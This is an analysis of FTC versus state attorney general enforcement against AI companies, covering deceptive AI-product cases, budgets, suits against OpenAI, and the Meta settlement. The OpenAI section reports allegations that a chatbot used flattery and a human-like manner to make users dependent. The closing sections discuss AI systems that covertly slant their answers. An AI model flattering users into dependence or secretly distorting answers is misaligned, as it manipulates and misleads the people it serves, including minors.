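Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. In the company's own testing, it was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing, which Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, compared to a coin flip (*Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, 2026). The final order requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims, notify customers and report to the FTC annually for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

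Air AI marketed "conversational AI" that it said could replace customer service staff, and allegedly promised buyers large earnings and refunds that it did not deliver. The FTC sued in August 2025 and announced an $18 million judgment in 2026. But the defendants could not pay, and the FTC settled for $50,000.

In May 2026, the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two marketing firms over a service called Active Listening. The companies told small businesses that the service used AI to pick up conversations through phones and smart speakers and target advertisements based on them. DiResta writes that it did neither, and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a markup. They agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC later made the orders final by a 2-0 vote, according to PPC Land.

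These cases were comparatively easy because the FTC could compare a specific promise with what the product did. In July 2026, the FTC made a proposal that could also reach frontier developers. It said that designing an AI system to distort its answers for an undisclosed purpose could be deceptive, because users reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy. An ordinary wrong answer would not count. A company could protect itself by disclosing the purpose somewhere more prominent than the fine print of its terms of service.

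The FTC is still acting against fake reviews. In the week it released Rytr from its order, it warned other companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, according to Mondaq. A business that posts fake reviews can therefore face a fine, while the company that sold it the writing tool is fairly safe from the FTC unless it knew or should have known about the deception.

### What the reversal means for the states

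The reversal does not bind state attorneys general. Ferguson and Meador interpreted Section 5 and cancelled a federal order, but they did not address state consumer protection statutes. The FTC's view that the Rytr complaint was too weak does not prevent a state from filing a better one.

A state attorney general could investigate a similar review-writing service and search review sites for text that matches the company's records. Florida could seek a penalty for a first violation. The company would cite the Rytr reversal in its defense. The reversal could carry some weight, since many state courts look to federal interpretations of Section 5 when they apply their own statutes, but the judge would be free to disagree with it.

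## Does the FTC have more capacity to police AI companies than the state attorneys general?

The FTC can run one investigation for the whole country, and it probably has more consumer protection staff than most individual states. The case that it has more capacity than all the states together is much weaker. By mid-November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, while the FTC was still gathering evidence. In August, the states had won a settlement worth at least $12 billion from Meta over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. But no state appears to have won a judgment or settlement against OpenAI, so the best evidence of what the states can achieve comes from social media cases.

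### Staff and money

In April 2026, the FTC asked Congress for $426.7 million and 1,183 full-time positions for the 2027 fiscal year. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* assigns 583 of those positions to consumer protection and 600 to competition. Congress had approved $383.6 million and 1,100 positions for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026).

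Few of the 583 would work on AI. The privacy and identity protection team has 71 positions, advertising practices has 69, and litigation technology and analysis has 38. The request lists no separate headcount for the FTC's Office of Technology. The consumer protection staff also pursue robocallers, ticket sellers and gyms that make it hard to cancel a membership.

More money would not necessarily change this. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC needed the increase to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, and the privacy team would stay at 71. A former FTC staffer who admires Ferguson's leadership wrote in Populist Solutions' *Fund the FTC* that the 2026 cuts had "undeniably had an impact on the agency's capacity".

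An equivalent figure for the states is difficult to produce. *Consumer Protection* (2021), a handbook chapter from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that consumer protection divisions differ in size and duties. Some handle residents' complaints or represent other state agencies, and many do work that most people would not call consumer protection.

If the divisions in the 50 states and the District of Columbia averaged just 12 people each, together they would have more staff than the FTC's 583. With one or two privacy specialists apiece, they would match the FTC's privacy team. Large states such as California almost certainly exceed these averages, so the states together probably have more staff. But they can't use their staff as efficiently, because the 51 offices repeat some of each other's work and a small office may have nobody who understands how a chatbot is trained.

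A small state can hire a private law firm instead. The firm Edelson represented Vermont, New Hampshire, Utah, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico against Meta (Edelson, 2026). Firms that sue for states often work for a share of the proceeds, which lets a state bring a case it could not otherwise afford.

The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that such lawyers urge states to sue over practices that other agencies already regulate, and to seek penalties out of proportion to the harm. It concedes that these cases are the exception but thinks they are becoming more common. A lawyer paid a percentage of the recovery does have a reason to prefer money to a safety measure. An attorney general can guard against this by keeping control of the settlement terms.

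The most thorough comparison of federal and state cases predates chatbots. In *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, Cox, Widman and Totten (2018) examined all 798 cases over unfair or deceptive practices that federal and state enforcers resolved in 2014, including settlements. They recorded nearly 200 variables, such as the parties, the alleged harm and the relief obtained. The states fell into seven groups, from "non-enforcers" to "heavies", that differed in how many cases they brought and whether they led joint actions.

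Cox and colleagues described enforcement and left its causes for later research, so their study does not show whether a bigger budget produces more cases. It does give reason not to treat the states as equally active. Widman later wrote that many states rushed to fill the gap when the first Trump administration weakened federal enforcement, according to Public Citizen's *Widman article examines whether state agencies changed their UDAP enforcement*.

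### What each has obtained

The FTC's strongest recent result, its 2025 settlement with Amazon, shows that it can take on one of the world's largest technology companies and win. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

The Amazon case also accounts for most of the agency's totals. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FTC obtained court orders for more than $1.8 billion in refunds or surrendered profits, and more than $1 billion in civil penalties. Without Amazon, the combined figure would be a little over $300 million. The FTC can fine a company for a first violation of the rules on online subscriptions, but it usually can't do so when a chatbot maker exaggerates its product's safety.

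The main state actions are at very different stages:

| State action in 2026 | Attorneys general | Stage | What the states have obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits against OpenAI, June to November | At least 11 | Complaints filed | Nothing yet |
| Notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy, October | 40 | Concerns raised, rights reserved | Nothing yet |
| New Mexico's case against Meta, March | 1 | Jury verdict | $375 million penalty |
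| Settlement with Meta, August | 51 | Federal judge approved the deal with 29 states | At least $12.19 billion over ten years, plus limits on teenagers' use |

#### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, the same day the FTC sent its document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These eight states coordinated their suits but filed separately so that local juries would hear them, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. They all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing and letting harm to minors spread.

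Zweifel-Keegan considers Arizona's complaint a good guide to the suits that rely entirely on consumer protection law. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and App Store ratings;
- concealed its use of flattery and a human-like manner to make users dependent;
- designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate age checks or testing;
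- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The last claim partly overlaps with the FTC's investigation. Because Arizona treats the incidents as deception, it would need to show that they mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

Several states also rely on laws that the FTC can't use. Arkansas cites a state privacy act that protects teenagers as well as younger children, and adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.

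The eight states are asking for civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could stop advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Such an order would go well beyond correcting an advertisement, and a state judge may hesitate to issue one that affects users everywhere.

Zweifel-Keegan writes that the complaints draw on the same limited set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts. The FTC may have better evidence, because in 2025 it ordered OpenAI to give sworn answers about its safeguards. The states could obtain similar records if their cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

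OpenAI replied that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The average is a weak defense, because a few teenagers could depend heavily on the chatbot while most use it briefly for homework.

California and Oregon sued OpenAI in November. California accuses it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon's suit concerns child safety, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

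#### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The 40 attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy have taken a more modest step, filing a notice that asks for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the company or its assets. Those assets include private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions.

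The notice is not a lawsuit or a finding that Character.AI broke the law. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' investigation had identified potential violations, and the states reserved the right to challenge a sale. The bankruptcy also shows a limit on large penalties, because Kentucky is seeking penalties and profits from a company that may have little money left to pay them.

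#### The Meta settlement

Meta had far more money. The states sued it in 2023, and the federal trial began on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join the settlement, according to News From The States.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought consumer protection claims to the trial, and 29 states brought claims under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. Other parties to the settlement did not take part in the trial.

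The widely reported $18 billion for Meta's settlement with the states is a maximum. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) puts the guaranteed payment to the states at $12.19 billion, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar terms. The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) gives the guaranteed sum as roughly $12.7 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly five times what Amazon agreed to pay in its settlement with the FTC. That lower sum averages about $24 million a year for each of the 51 jurisdictions over ten years, though actual shares depend on population.

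Meta also has to change its products. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says Meta must also improve its age checks and stop making misleading statements about safety. An independent auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and most requirements last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). State attorneys general can therefore negotiate and supervise detailed rules for a product used nationwide.

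Reaching that point took almost three years and the start of a trial. A chatbot maker could replace its main model several times in that period. The states will also have to prove a different kind of harm, because a chatbot can injure someone through a single piece of advice as well as through long hours of use.

A state can also win alone. In March, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case about online predators, according to Claims Journal (2026).

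### Political control

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case over President Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner. The Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of some independent agencies from being fired at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The president can now fire a commissioner for pursuing a company against his wishes.

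The FTC had already aligned itself with the White House. In its April budget request, the agency asked for money "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that Trump set up to deal with AI. In October, the force responded to Anthropic's incidents on government systems by announcing that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix them. The FTC sent its document demands the following week.

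Curi describes the demands as one of several steps the administration has taken to try to show that it is firm with AI companies. White House backing may well have sped up the demands, although the investigation had begun in the summer. A chair with the president's support doesn't have to persuade commissioners from the other party. Ferguson's place on the force may also help him learn about incidents early.

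The FTC's closeness to the White House also makes its enforcement less dependable. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order after the White House told it to look for orders that burdened AI innovation. A president who wants action against AI companies in October could want their cooperation by spring, and if the FTC quietly drops an investigation, there is no public decision to challenge. Political direction therefore helps the FTC start a case more than it helps sustain one through years of litigation.

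State attorneys general are politicians too, and most have to win elections. The eight who sued OpenAI on October 14 were seven Republicans and one Democrat, Arizona's Kris Mayes. All 15 who began investigating the company's Hugging Face breach in August are Republicans. The attorneys general of California and Oregon, who sued in November, are Democrats.

This mix makes the suits hard to dismiss as opposition to Trump or a one-party campaign. It also protects the wider effort. A new attorney general in Iowa could drop Iowa's case but could not stop Arizona's, and the White House cannot fire any state attorney general.

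### The FTC's proposed policy on state AI laws

The administration has also tried to restrain the states through the FTC. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state law leads AI developers to alter their models' outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC responded with its July 2026 proposal on distorted AI outputs, which the commissioners voted 2-0 to release for comment.

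Under the proposal, a company that secretly steers its model's answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving users, who expect accuracy, even if it does this to comply with state law. The main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version required companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage some groups, and the revised version can make them liable for discrimination by customers who use their products.

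The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. This doctrine, called implied preemption, can apply when a company cannot obey both laws. But the proposal accepts that clear disclosure may prevent deception. If so, a company could follow Colorado's law, disclose this to its users, and still comply with Section 5, which leaves much less conflict to support preemption.

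The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others who signed its comment argue that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, in breach of the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). They also argue that the agency cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so. EPIC (2026) denies that companies could violate Section 5 by complying with state AI laws. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) objects that the FTC offers no evidence of what consumers expect. This criticism is fair because the FTC's theory depends on those expectations, though a survey could partly answer it.

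The statement would have limited legal force even in final form. A policy statement explains how an agency plans to enforce the law, but it doesn't repeal a state statute or bind a judge. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the scope of implied preemption as unresolved. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC took comments until July 31 and did not say when it announced the proposal whether or when it would adopt a final version.

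The proposal's reasoning doesn't cover ordinary deception suits. When Arizona accuses OpenAI of lying about safety, it is asking the company to tell the truth, which Section 5 also requires. Arizona's claim about flattery resembles the FTC's theory, since telling users what they want to hear is not the same as aiming for accuracy.

A conflict is more likely over remedies. If a state court ordered OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers questions on a disputed subject, the company could cite the FTC's statement in its defense. It would have a much weaker argument against an order to check users' ages, delete children's data or stop promoting protections that don't work.
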